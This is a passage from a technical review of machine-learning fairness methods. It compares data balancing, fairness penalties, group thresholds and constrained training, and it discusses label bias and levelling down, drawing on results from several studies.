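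The equalised odds penalty also substantially improved worst-cell accuracy on MultiNLI, but the statistical parity penalty did not. Balancing had helped little on this dataset in Idrissi and colleagues' tests.

### Four cases

In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) asked when balancing is enough. They balanced the data to the Kamiran–Calders target, mostly by subsampling. In the table, a method succeeds if the model performs equally well regardless of how strongly the label and attribute are linked in the test data, and if no other model performs better.

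| Case | Balancing alone | Matching penalty, unbalanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes features, link is purely spurious | Succeeds | Equalised odds penalty succeeds |
| Features cause label, link is purely spurious | Equally good on all test data, but not the best model | Statistical parity penalty succeeds |
| Label causes features, a second attribute also predicts the label | Fails | Equalised odds penalty fails |
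| Label causes features, some features depend on label and attribute together | Fails | Equalised odds penalty succeeds |

They illustrated the cases with altered data. In three cases, a small network classified handwritten digits as below 5 or not, and a patch of red or blue noise at the top of the image served as the attribute. In the other, BERT predicted the helpfulness of Amazon reviews in which common words had one of two meaningless endings.

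The equalised odds gap here is the average of two differences between the groups' mean scores, one for positives and one for negatives. The last three columns come from test data with no link between label and attribute. (The paper's formula for worst-group accuracy describes whole groups, but the figures are only possible for cells.)

| Task | Training data | Accuracy, same link as in training | Accuracy, no link | Worst-cell accuracy | Equalised odds gap |
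|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, spurious colour | Original | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% | 0.539 |
| Digits, spurious colour | Balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% | 0.018 |
| Reviews | Equal classes only | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% | 0.542 |
| Reviews | Balanced | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% | 0.060 |
| Digits, second attribute | Balanced | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% | 0.094 |
| Digits, entangled colour | Balanced | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 0.554 |

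When the colour was purely spurious, balancing the data worked almost perfectly. A further test could no longer recover the colour from the network's internal representation, so the network had apparently stopped encoding it.

On the reviews, balancing also made the model much fairer, but accuracy fell from 65.8% to 57.4%. That comparison exaggerates the drop, because the unbalanced model was tested on data like its training data, where it could still use the shortcut. On reviews without the link that the shortcut relies on, the balanced model was slightly more accurate, though the difference is within the uncertainty.

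In the entangled case, the noise was one colour if either the label or the attribute was 1, and the other colour if both were 0. If the label and attribute are independent and each is 1 half the time, the label is 1 in two-thirds of the examples with the first colour and 0 in all those with the second. A model that relies on colour then gives an average score of 2/3 to the group with attribute 1 and 1/3 to the other group, even though the data are balanced. Balancing left a gap of 0.554, but Schrouff and colleagues give no figure for unbalanced training. Adding an equalised odds penalty of medium strength markedly improved the worst cell.

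The second attribute, a green cross on the left or right of the image, also predicted the label. Balancing label and colour left the cross usable as a shortcut and weakly correlated with the colour. Adding an equalised odds penalty then reduced worst-cell accuracy to chance level. The researchers think the network ended up relying on the cross alone.

### Why balancing first can make a penalty enforce the wrong thing

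In tasks where the features cause the label, balancing the data before adding a penalty to remove the remaining bias can change which independence the penalty should enforce.

Suppose there are 400 reviews, half upbeat and half critical, and half of each kind are detailed. Detail makes a review more helpful. Upbeat reviews also get more helpful votes, but only because a common cause, such as the type of product, affects both tone and votes. Kamiran–Calders weights are 0.77 for upbeat reviews voted helpful and critical reviews voted unhelpful, and 1.43 for the rest.

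| Reviews | Number | Voted helpful | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upbeat, detailed | 100 | 90 | 84 |
| Upbeat, brief | 100 | 40 | 116 |
| Critical, detailed | 100 | 60 | 116 |
| Critical, brief | 100 | 10 | 84 |

Before balancing, half of the reviews in each group are detailed. A classifier that scores reviews only on detail gives both groups the same average score, so a statistical parity penalty is zero and does not change the classifier.

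Balancing then raises the weight of upbeat reviews that readers found unhelpful, and 60 of those 70 are brief. It also raises the weight of critical reviews that readers found helpful, and 60 of those 70 are detailed. In the weighted data, 42% of upbeat reviews and 58% of critical ones are detailed, so the classifier that uses only detail now has a gap between its group averages. The penalty therefore pushes it to ignore detail, its one legitimate cue, or to compensate by favouring upbeat reviews.

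Switching to an equalised odds penalty doesn't help. Among the helpful reviews, 69% of the upbeat ones and 86% of the critical ones are detailed. Balancing can't change these figures because it gives every review in a cell the same weight.

Balancing also leaves some of the shortcut in place. Among detailed reviews, the weighted share voted helpful is 83% for upbeat reviews and 74% for critical ones, compared with 90% and 60% before balancing. So balancing doesn't necessarily make a model fully robust on such tasks, though it came close in the experiment.

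Schrouff and colleagues saw the conflict on the Amazon reviews. When they trained on unbalanced data, a medium or strong statistical parity penalty made accuracy nearly constant, however strong the link was in the test data. Medium penalties on balanced data made accuracy vary more with the strength of that link, and accuracy was lower overall than on unbalanced data at similar penalty strengths.

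### When a penalty needs balanced data

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, but they studied tasks where the label causes the features. They recommend combining Kamiran–Calders weights with a statistical parity penalty and show that using the penalty without the weights makes models less accurate.

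When base rates differ, a statistical parity penalty punishes even a perfect classifier. Kamiran–Calders weights make the base rates equal, so if the penalty uses the same weights, a perfect classifier has no gap and the penalty no longer conflicts with accuracy. (Balancing only the group sizes, as Laakom and colleagues did, wouldn't achieve this.) The two papers are therefore compatible:

| Task | Penalty that fits unbalanced data | Penalty that fits balanced data |
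|---|---|---|
| Label causes features | Equalised odds | Equalised odds or statistical parity |
| Features cause label, through a common cause | Statistical parity | Neither, in general |

Real tasks can be hard to assign to a row. A person's hair colour affects how their photograph looks, but CelebA's "attractive" label records an annotator's reaction to the photograph. Toxicity labels also come from people who have read the comment, which suggests that CivilComments belongs in the second row.

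Adding a penalty to weighting helps when data is limited. The few examples from rare cells then have large weights, so the result depends heavily on which examples happen to be in the sample. A penalty reduces this problem by ruling out models that use the shortcut. With unlimited data, weighting alone would remove the shortcut, and the penalty would be unnecessary.

Makar and colleagues quantify the penalty's benefit for linear models. Let r be the largest size of the relevant part of the input, and s the largest size of the part along which the groups differ. A standard bound on how far a model can overfit n examples is proportional to √(r² + s²)/√n under ordinary regularisation, and to r/√n when the penalty is fully enforced. If r is 3 and s is 4, the bound falls from 5/√n to 3/√n, and ordinary regularisation would need about 2.8 times as many examples to reach the same bound. These are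 upper limits, so the real benefit could be smaller.

They tested the combination on CheXpert X-rays, using a DenseNet-121 to tell scans with pneumonia from scans with no findings. They removed healthy women from the training data until 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men didn't. The table gives AUROC on test scans with the same link between sex and pneumonia, and on test scans where half of each sex had pneumonia.

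| Training | Same link | No link |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with weight decay | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Statistical parity penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Equalised odds penalty only | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weights and statistical parity penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

When the link disappeared, combining the penalty with weighting beat weighting alone by 0.06 AUROC, about three times the standard error over five runs. This is good evidence that adding a penalty can improve on balancing alone, although part of the gain may come from a stricter procedure for choosing among the trained models. The experiment measured overall AUROC, not the gap between the sexes, and it didn't include subsampling.

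Zhang and colleagues found no such benefit on X-rays, but their training and test scans came from the same population. Makar and colleagues, by contrast, created a very strong shortcut and then removed it.

In theory, the equalised odds penalty also fits this task, even without weights. Makar and colleagues suspect that small batches made it unreliable.

### Several correlated attributes

Real photographs contain many attributes that could act like the green cross. Schrouff and colleagues looked for signs of this on CelebA's hair colours, using a VGG network and balanced test data.

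| Training | Accuracy | Worst-cell accuracy | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 79.1% | 31.4% | 0.243 |
| Balanced data | 83.9% | 67.4% | 0.125 |
| Balanced data, pretrained network | 87.4% | 72.6% | 0.111 |
| Original data, equalised odds penalty | 81.3% | 14.6% | 0.001 |

The penalty nearly eliminated the gap but made performance on the worst cell much worse than under ordinary training. Since the sexes' average scores were almost identical, the network was probably about equally bad at that label for both, which would be levelling down. However, the worst-cell figure varied by about 17 points between runs.

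The researchers used these results to work out why balancing had left a gap. Pretraining should have helped if the network's internal features were poor, but it hardly changed the gap. The penalty should have improved the worst cell if the features were entangled, but it didn't. The most likely remaining explanation is another attribute, although they found no single attribute strongly correlated with hair colour in the balanced data. Many weak correlations, or an unlabelled attribute, could have the same effect.

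One remedy is to balance more attributes at once. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this on CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions and can then classify images by comparing them with written labels. They trained more than 150 models, most of them on a billion image–caption pairs. One version of the data had equal numbers of men and women and no correlation between gender and occupation. Another also removed the correlations between gender and many related concepts, such as "computer" and "briefcase", because a model might still link pilots with men if cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data.

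Both versions reduced bias, but the extra concepts had mixed effects. They reduced the models' tendency to favour "man" over "woman" for images that gave no evidence of gender. But adding them was less effective at reducing the link between gender and occupation than balancing those two alone. The researchers think this is because one set of weights can't always satisfy all the requirements at once.

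Using balanced data for only the last 10% of training was enough to correct the general preference for one gender. But the link between gender and occupation weakened only in proportion to the time spent on balanced data, so the researchers recommend balancing from the start.

Even then, much of the bias remained. The researchers tested a newer model, trained on ten billion better-filtered examples, by showing it a man and a woman and asking which one had a given occupation. Balancing, with the extra concepts included, reduced the largest gap in how often the model chose each gender from 38.8 to 29.9 points on one set of photographs and from 28.4 to 20.5 on another. The model also became slightly more accurate at classification and at matching images with captions. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing should be combined with other methods, such as changes to training, but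 they didn't test a combination.

### When the labels are biased

All of these results assume that the labels are accurate. If annotators or institutions have overlooked positives in one group, a model that fits the recorded labels well will repeat the mistake. In that case, a fairness term or data balancing might make the model more accurate as well as fairer.

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) analyses this mathematically. It assumes that the groups have the same true base rate, that the best classifier is equally accurate for both, and that only group B's data are biased. Suppose two-thirds of the people in group B whom the best classifier marks positive are truly positive. If two-thirds of group B's positives are missing from the training data, negatives outnumber positives even among these people, and ordinary training may mark everyone in group B as negative. Tripling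 the weight of the remaining positives restores the original balance.

Mislabelling makes the choice of penalty matter more. Suppose each group has 50 true positives among 100 people, and annotators record a random 20 of group B's positives as negative. A perfect classifier still finds all 30 recorded positives, so its true-positive rate is 1 in both groups. But it appears to make 20 false positives among group B's 70 recorded negatives and none in group A. It therefore satisfies a requirement of equal true-positive rates but violates equalised odds. Uneven label quality, as in the chest X-rays, can distort a penalty in a similar way. Blum and Stangl prove that requiring equal true-positive rates recovers the best classifier under a wide range of biases, as long as the labels aren't too noisy and group A is large enough. Equalised odds and statistical parity don't recover it as generally.

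Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, give conditions under which reweighting recovers the unbiased classifier:

- The true labels satisfy the chosen fairness criterion. For statistical parity, this means equal true base rates.
- The biased labels are as close to the true ones as the amount of bias allows, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. For statistical parity, the bias then multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group.
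- The weights exactly reverse that factor.

For example, if bias halves the odds of a positive label in group B, a member with a true 60% chance has a recorded chance of 43%. Doubling the weight of group B's positives relative to its negatives restores the 60%. Training on the weighted data is equivalent to training on the true labels, apart from a change in how often each kind of person appears. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the result approaches the unbiased classifier.

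The second condition holds only when annotators' prejudice mainly affects borderline cases, because halving the odds of a positive label lowers a 90% chance only to 82% but a 50% chance to 33%. If annotators instead overlook half of all positives, the 90% chance falls to 45%, and no single weight can correct both clear and borderline cases.

Nobody knows the right factor in advance, so Jiang and Nachum repeatedly train a classifier, measure its unfairness and adjust the weights. Their method is therefore closer to the reductions approach than to data balancing with fixed weights. In one test, they changed 20% of the training labels for handwritten digits to "2" and set the method's target to 10% of predictions being 2s. Their method's accuracy on correctly labelled test digits was 96.2%, compared with 94.1% for a penalty whose strength adjusts during training, 88.2% for ordinary training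 and 97.9% for training on the true labels. The researchers knew the correct rate in this test, but on real data the method treats any gap it finds as label bias, even if the groups really differ.

*Reweighting is not Harmless* shows the harm from that mistake in simulations where the labels are accurate and the groups' true rates differ. The Kamiran–Calders weights pull every group's rate towards the overall base rate, which is close to the larger group's rate, so a small group's rate moves furthest. The table shows the results for whichever group had the condition more often.

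| Size of the group with the higher rate | Rates of the condition | Rise in its miss rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the data | 13.5% against 10% | 6.1 points | 82 |
| 50% | 13.5% against 10% | 3.6 points | 48 |
| 80% | 10% against 7% | 2.0 points | 20 |

The rise for the small group was between 3.9 and 6.2 points with all six types of classifier tested. A decision tree had almost no gap in miss rates before reweighting, but the weights created a 4.3-point gap that disadvantaged the small group.

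In postpartum depression data, a difference in recorded rates between groups could be real or could come from unequal screening. If a minority group has more cases and doctors record them accurately, reweighting lowers the group's predicted risk and more of its patients go without help. If its members are less likely to be screened, the records may show fewer cases than in the majority, and reweighting would raise the group's predicted risk towards the truth. Checking whether a group's recorded rate is accurate requires evidence beyond the labels, such as screening a random sample of patients from every group.

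## Whether the advantage survives equal accuracy and equal tuning

Published comparisons can be misleading because many report a single accuracy and a single fairness gap for each method. A fairness regulariser produces a different model for each value of its weight λ, and these models trace a curve of accuracy against unfairness, whereas a fixed set of balancing weights gives only one point.

The numbers in this table are invented to show the problem.

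| Model | Accuracy | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Regulariser, λ = 0.5 | 90% | 10 points |
| Regulariser, λ = 1 | 88% | 8 points |
| Regulariser, λ = 2 | 84% | 4 points |
| Balanced data | 88% | 6 points |
| Balanced data, then separate group thresholds | 86% | 3 points |

At λ = 1, where the regulariser and balancing are equally accurate, the regulariser has the larger gap. A paper that reported only λ = 2 would show the regulariser with the smaller gap, 4 points against 6, but that model is also four points less accurate than the balanced one. An engineer willing to give up some accuracy can do better than λ = 2 on both accuracy and gap by adjusting the balanced model's thresholds.

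Balancing can also be tuned to give a range of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. Raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1 gives anything from ordinary training to full balancing. At a power of one half, for example, Kamiran–Calders weights of 0.75 and 1.5 become 0.87 and 1.22. The comparisons described earlier mostly used only full balancing, so they compared a single balancing setting with the best of several settings for the fairness term.

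### What has to be equal

A fair comparison uses the same architecture and pretraining for both methods, since a better base network can make any fairness method look good. It also needs equal tuning. Suppose every setting of a method has the same true gap, but the measured gap varies by chance between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 10 runs will then look about 3 points fairer than average, and the best of 50 about 4.5 points fairer. Reporting results on separate test data removes most of this luck, but the method with more trials still has more chances to find a setting that really is better.

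The comparison also depends on the rule for choosing the final model. Jung and colleagues chose the smallest gap among settings that kept 95% of the baseline's accuracy, which favors methods that can give up some accuracy for a smaller gap. In the chest X-ray study, the researchers chose by the worst-off group's AUROC, which kept the penalties weak.

Methods should also have the same access to group labels in training, in validation and at decision time. Each method also needs enough runs. With five runs per method and a standard deviation of 2 points for each, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a lead of 2 points could easily be chance.

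### Undoing the adjustment and redoing it

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that two errors had made post-processing look worse than it is. Researchers compared methods built on different base models. They also compared methods that leave some gap with post-processing that removes it completely, which costs more accuracy. Cruz and Hardt dealt with both problems as follows:

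1. On each dataset, they trained 1,000 models, using 50 random hyperparameter settings for each of 20 combinations of model type and fairness method (or none).
2. They "unprocessed" every model by giving each group whichever threshold made the decisions most accurate, ignoring fairness.
3. They picked the model with the highest accuracy after this step on validation data.
4. For that one model, they found the most accurate group thresholds at each permitted equalised odds gap, in steps of one percentage point.
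5. They compared the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models on test data.

In the 60/30 example, unprocessing the model trained with Kamiran–Calders weights means using thresholds of 0.35 for group A and 0.66 for group B. These thresholds exactly cancel the shift that the weights cause and restore the unweighted model's decisions. Under those ideal conditions, the weighted and unweighted models contain the same information and differ only in where they place the cutoff between positive and negative decisions.

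Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models in 11 scenarios, using five census tasks and a medical survey. In every scenario, group thresholds on the most accurate model matched or beat all the other models, within 95% confidence intervals. Finding the thresholds usually took a few seconds once the scores were available, while the reductions approach took 10 to 100 times as long as training the base model.

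Fairness methods can still be useful in training. In three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing had been trained with a fairness method. Such methods can apparently produce better scores, perhaps because they use more computation. But developers can wait until after training to choose how much unfairness to allow.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this result. Hardt and colleagues proved that if a model's scores are close to the best possible, setting a separate threshold for each group gives a classifier close to the best possible fair one. Gradient boosting, which builds an ensemble of decision trees and performed best on every census task, probably produces such scores on tables with a million rows. A deep network that predicts hair colour partly from sex may not, because it ranks people badly within each sex. Thresholds cannot correct that ranking,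 but balancing or a penalty might.

Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, and they measured unfairness only by equalised odds. They didn't include Kamiran–Calders weights, subsampling or a gap penalty on a neural network, so their result casts doubt on both remedies but doesn't show which is better. Their thresholds require each person's race at decision time, which many systems don't have or may not use.

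### Methods that solve different problems

Equal tuning does not make methods comparable if they aim at different things. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) lists four ways in which fairness methods differ: the stage at which they act, how they define the groups, which metric they target, and whether they adjust yes-or-no decisions or the scores behind them. Its benchmark runs ten methods at a range of strengths and reports each method's best performance within a fixed limit on unfairness, averaged over five seeds. This avoids comparing a single result from one method with a full trade-off curve from another.

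Judging methods by their scores instead of their decisions can reverse their ranking. On a census task about public health insurance, Cruz and Hardt's threshold method kept accuracy above 78%, about the same as an ordinary network's 78.8%. But when Defrance and colleagues judged the methods by scores, its AUROC was only 68% to 70%, compared with 81.2% for the ordinary network, probably because the method outputs decisions and a high AUROC requires a fine-grained ranking of cases.

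The same benchmark includes a resampling method and two penalties from the fairret library. When the researchers judged scores by equal opportunity and checked sex, age and race separately, resampling missed even the loosest fairness limit at every strength. Both penalties met it with an AUROC of at least 81.0%. This test didn't suit the resampling method, which can't target several attributes separately. When the researchers measured statistical parity in actual decisions, using groups that combined the attributes, none of the three methods met the strictest limit. At a looser limit, resampling reached 78.7% accuracy and the penalties reached 78.6% and 78.5%. The penalties' advantage therefore depended on the problem. All these results come from tabular data.

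### Post-processing in 2026

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested how dependable group thresholds are by applying Fairlearn's threshold tool to eight tabular evaluations, on subjects such as reoffending, lending and education. Each pairing of a model with a dataset counted as one case. The thresholds reduced the disparity in 9 of the 14 cases where the SPD started above 20 points. They increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 5, although four cases are too few to establish a rule.

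All five failures among the large disparities reversed under one of two checks. One was to set a minimum group size, and the other was to fit the thresholds on data that the model hadn't trained on. The second check matters especially for deep networks. If a network has nearly memorised its training examples, its scores on them say little about its scores on new people, and thresholds fitted to them will be wrong. (Cruz and Hardt fitted theirs on validation data.)

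Narla also found that identical runs gave different results until the random seed was fixed inside the tool, because the tool makes some decisions partly by chance. Two people in the same group with the same score can therefore get different decisions.

Post-processing doesn't always need a recorded group. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, derive the most accurate fair classifier when only the features are available. For statistical parity, it adds a correction to the score of each class i:

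Σ λ(i, a) × [ 1 − P(a | x) / P(a) ]

The sum runs over the groups a, and P(a | x) is the probability that someone with features x belongs to group a. If two groups are the same size and λ is 0.1 for group A and −0.1 for group B, the score drops by 0.16 for someone who is 90% likely to belong to group A and stays the same for someone equally likely to belong to either group.

The researchers reach this classifier either by retraining with changing weights on the errors or by correcting a finished model. In theory, both methods approach the same best trade-off as the amount of data grows. When they combined the methods on two tabular datasets, the result usually fell between those of the two used separately. They also tested both on CelebA, but compared each only with other methods of the same type, so the experiments don't show which is better for deep networks.

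### Networks that infer the group

*Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) found that regularisers and group thresholds differ less than they seem to. The apparent advantage of regularisers is that the trained network doesn't need a person's sex or race as an input, while group thresholds do.

In one study, researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on CelebA with a penalty on the squared gap in average scores between groups. They tried 12 values of the penalty's weight, λ, for each of 72 pairs of target and sensitive attribute. They then trained a linear classifier to recover the sensitive attribute from each network's last layer. In 71 of the 72 pairs, recovery tended to become more accurate as λ rose. When the target was "attractive" and the sensitive attribute was sex, accuracy rose by more than 8 percentage points to 98%. The penalty had made the network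 encode sex more clearly, apparently so that it could treat women and men differently.

To test this, the researchers built a network that does so openly. It has two outputs, f(x) for the task and g(x) for the group, and its final score is

F(x) = f(x) + a₁ × g(x) + a₂

where a₁ and a₂ are constants. Since both outputs are linear functions of the same last layer, they merge into one, and the result has the same architecture as an ordinary network. With suitable constants, it reproduced a regularised network's decisions about as well as retraining that network from a different random start. Subtracting the group output from a regularised network similarly gave back the decisions of an ordinary one.

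Lohaus and colleagues then replaced each person's g(x) with a typical value for the other sex. For the fairest "attractive" models, this changed up to 30% of decisions, whereas retraining changed about 7%. Few decisions changed for "smiling", where the penalty had reduced the SPD only from 15 to 10 points.

At equal disparity, the two-output network had similar accuracy to the regularised networks, and it needed one training run instead of one for each λ. On eight tasks with sex as the attribute, the regulariser halved the SPD on five and cut it by 80% on only one, while the two-output network achieved both reductions on all eight.

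A preprocessing method that changes labels behaved like the regulariser, but it is not a form of data balancing. Balancing may work differently, since Schrouff and colleagues found that it removed a purely spurious colour cue from a network's internal representation. Lohaus and colleagues also don't expect their result to hold for adversarial methods, which try to remove information about the group.

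The finding matters legally because a 1991 amendment to Title VII, the main US law on employment discrimination, forbids different cutoff scores on employment tests by race or sex, even to help a disadvantaged group. Lohaus and colleagues argue that a regularised network can amount to using different cutoffs and would probably be unlawful in many US settings, though this argument has not been tested in court. They want US law to permit these methods explicitly. European law allows more room for such corrections.

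### Setting a limit instead of tuning λ

The right λ is hard to guess because it has no natural unit. An alternative is to state the largest difference allowed between groups and let the training algorithm find the penalty strength. In the augmented Lagrangian method, each limit has a multiplier y that plays the role of λ. After each batch, the program updates it:

new y = old y + η × (measured difference − limit)

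where η is a step size. The pressure grows while the model exceeds the limit and eases once the model is within it.

*Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) compared four fairness-constrained algorithms with ordinary training and a fairret penalty. The networks had two hidden layers and predicted whether each of 17,917 people in Oklahoma had a high income. The four algorithms limited the difference in loss between white and non-white people. The table shows averages over ten runs on test data, with gaps on the researchers' own scale, where lower is fairer.

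| Training | Error | Statistical parity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.9% | 0.098 | 0.155 |
| Penalty | 21.1% | 0.091 | 0.141 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 24.4% | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 22.3% | 0.083 | 0.108 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 23.9% | 0.086 | 0.123 |
| Switching subgradient | 21.2% | 0.103 | 0.168 |

The Lagrangian methods have the smallest gaps, but they also make more errors, so this comparison is again not at equal accuracy. A crude calculation shows how much that matters. If we replaced a random 30% of the ordinary network's predictions with "low income", both of its gaps would shrink by 30%, to 0.069 and 0.108. Its error would rise to 24% at most, since no more than 31% of either group has a high income. The smoothed Lagrangian method reaches the same equalised odds gap with an error of 22.3%, less than two percentage points better,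 and its statistical parity gap is larger.

The evidence on tuning is stronger. Raising the penalty's multiplier from 2 to 4 increased the validation loss from 0.42 to 0.68, close to the 0.7 of an untrained network. Across 12 settings of the Lagrangian methods, the loss stayed between 0.42 and 0.46. But the switching subgradient method was as sensitive to its step sizes as the penalty was to its multiplier, so setting a limit doesn't always make tuning easier. In a second experiment with five groups, a tuned penalty performed about as well as the constrained methods. Kliachkin and colleagues note that no existing algorithm has a guarantee for problems of this kind. The limit also applies to losses, so the engineer still has to check the gap in decisions.

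### Levelling down

A method can narrow the gap between groups more than another method at equal overall accuracy without improving accuracy for either group. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, trained CelebA networks with an equal opportunity penalty at several strengths. As the gap between the sexes closed, the accuracy of the worse-served sex also fell. They then tested a range of existing methods, including oversampling, adversarial training and regularisers, on 13 labels. Each method lowered the average accuracy of the worse-served sex compared with that method's baseline.

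Their explanation is that the network fits the training data almost perfectly, as described earlier, so a penalty on training errors has almost nothing to reduce. But a method can still shrink the gap on new images by making the network worse overall. Negative group weights produce the same result more directly.

The finding on oversampling seems to contradict Idrissi and colleagues, who found that balancing improves accuracy for the worst group. The results probably differ because Idrissi and colleagues measured accuracy for cells, such as blond men, while Zietlow and colleagues measured it for each sex as a whole. Only 2% of CelebA's men are blond, so if balancing raised accuracy by 40 points for blond men and lowered it by one point for other men, accuracy for men as a whole would fall by about 0.2 points.

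Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging models by the group they perform worst on and collecting more data for that group. Their method approximates the extra data collection by generating synthetic photographs. The adaptive version generates them for whichever group is doing worst on held-out data. The table gives averages over 32 labels, in per cent or percentage points.

| Groups | Training images | Training | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equal opportunity difference |
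|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sexes | 10,000 | Ordinary | 89.4 | 85.7 | 23.2 |
| Two sexes | 10,000 | Adaptive synthetic images | 89.6 | 85.9 | 25.0 |
| Four cells | 160,000 | Ordinary | 87.4 | 61.7 | 22.0 |
| Four cells | 160,000 | Synthetic images for all | 87.3 | 61.8 | 21.9 |
| Four cells | 160,000 | Adaptive synthetic images | 85.8 | 68.1 | 12.3 |

With two groups, results improved slightly for the worse-served sex while the equal opportunity difference grew, so anyone who looked only at that gap would have rejected the better model. With four cells and 160,000 training images, synthetic images noticeably improved the worst cell only when the program directed them at it. Directing them is a form of balancing that adapts to the model, and it lowered overall accuracy by 1.6 points. With only 10,000 training images, undirected synthetic images also helped, raising worst-cell accuracy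 from 62.2% to 63.5%, compared with 64.4% for directed ones.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) traces levelling down to how engineers choose models, and points out that most fairness metrics require equal rates but don't specify the level. Suppose a model is right for 90% of group A and 80% of group B, and nothing in the data would improve it for group B. The most accurate model with equal rates is then right for 80% of both. Group thresholds have the same weakness. Cruz and Hardt note that exact equalised odds can keep every group but one below its best accuracy, partly by randomising decisions, and that allowing a small gap between groups reduces this loss of accuracy.

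The objection has two good replies. The first is that accuracy measured on biased labels may not be worth protecting. Defrance and colleagues tested this with records of 856 school pupils. They trained models on people's guesses about which pupils would succeed, then scored the models against both the guesses and the real outcomes. Fairer models matched the guesses less accurately but predicted the real outcomes more accurately. Methods with the best trade-off on the guesses also did worse on the real outcomes, so a benchmark with biased labels can rank methods in the wrong order. The dataset is small, but few others record both kinds of label. Measuring worst-group accuracy doesn't solve the problem of biased labels, because it relies on the same labels.

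The second reply is that the law may require similar selection rates. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, selecting one group at less than 80% of the most-favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. The classifier in the 60/30 example marks 58% of group A and 34% of group B as positive, a ratio of 0.59. Marking 13 more of group B's negatives as positive raises the ratio to 0.81 and lowers accuracy from 90% to 83.5%. Exact parity would lower it to 78%. Group A loses nothing from the smaller change, but the simplest way to make it is a lower cutoff for group B, which Title VII forbids for employment tests.
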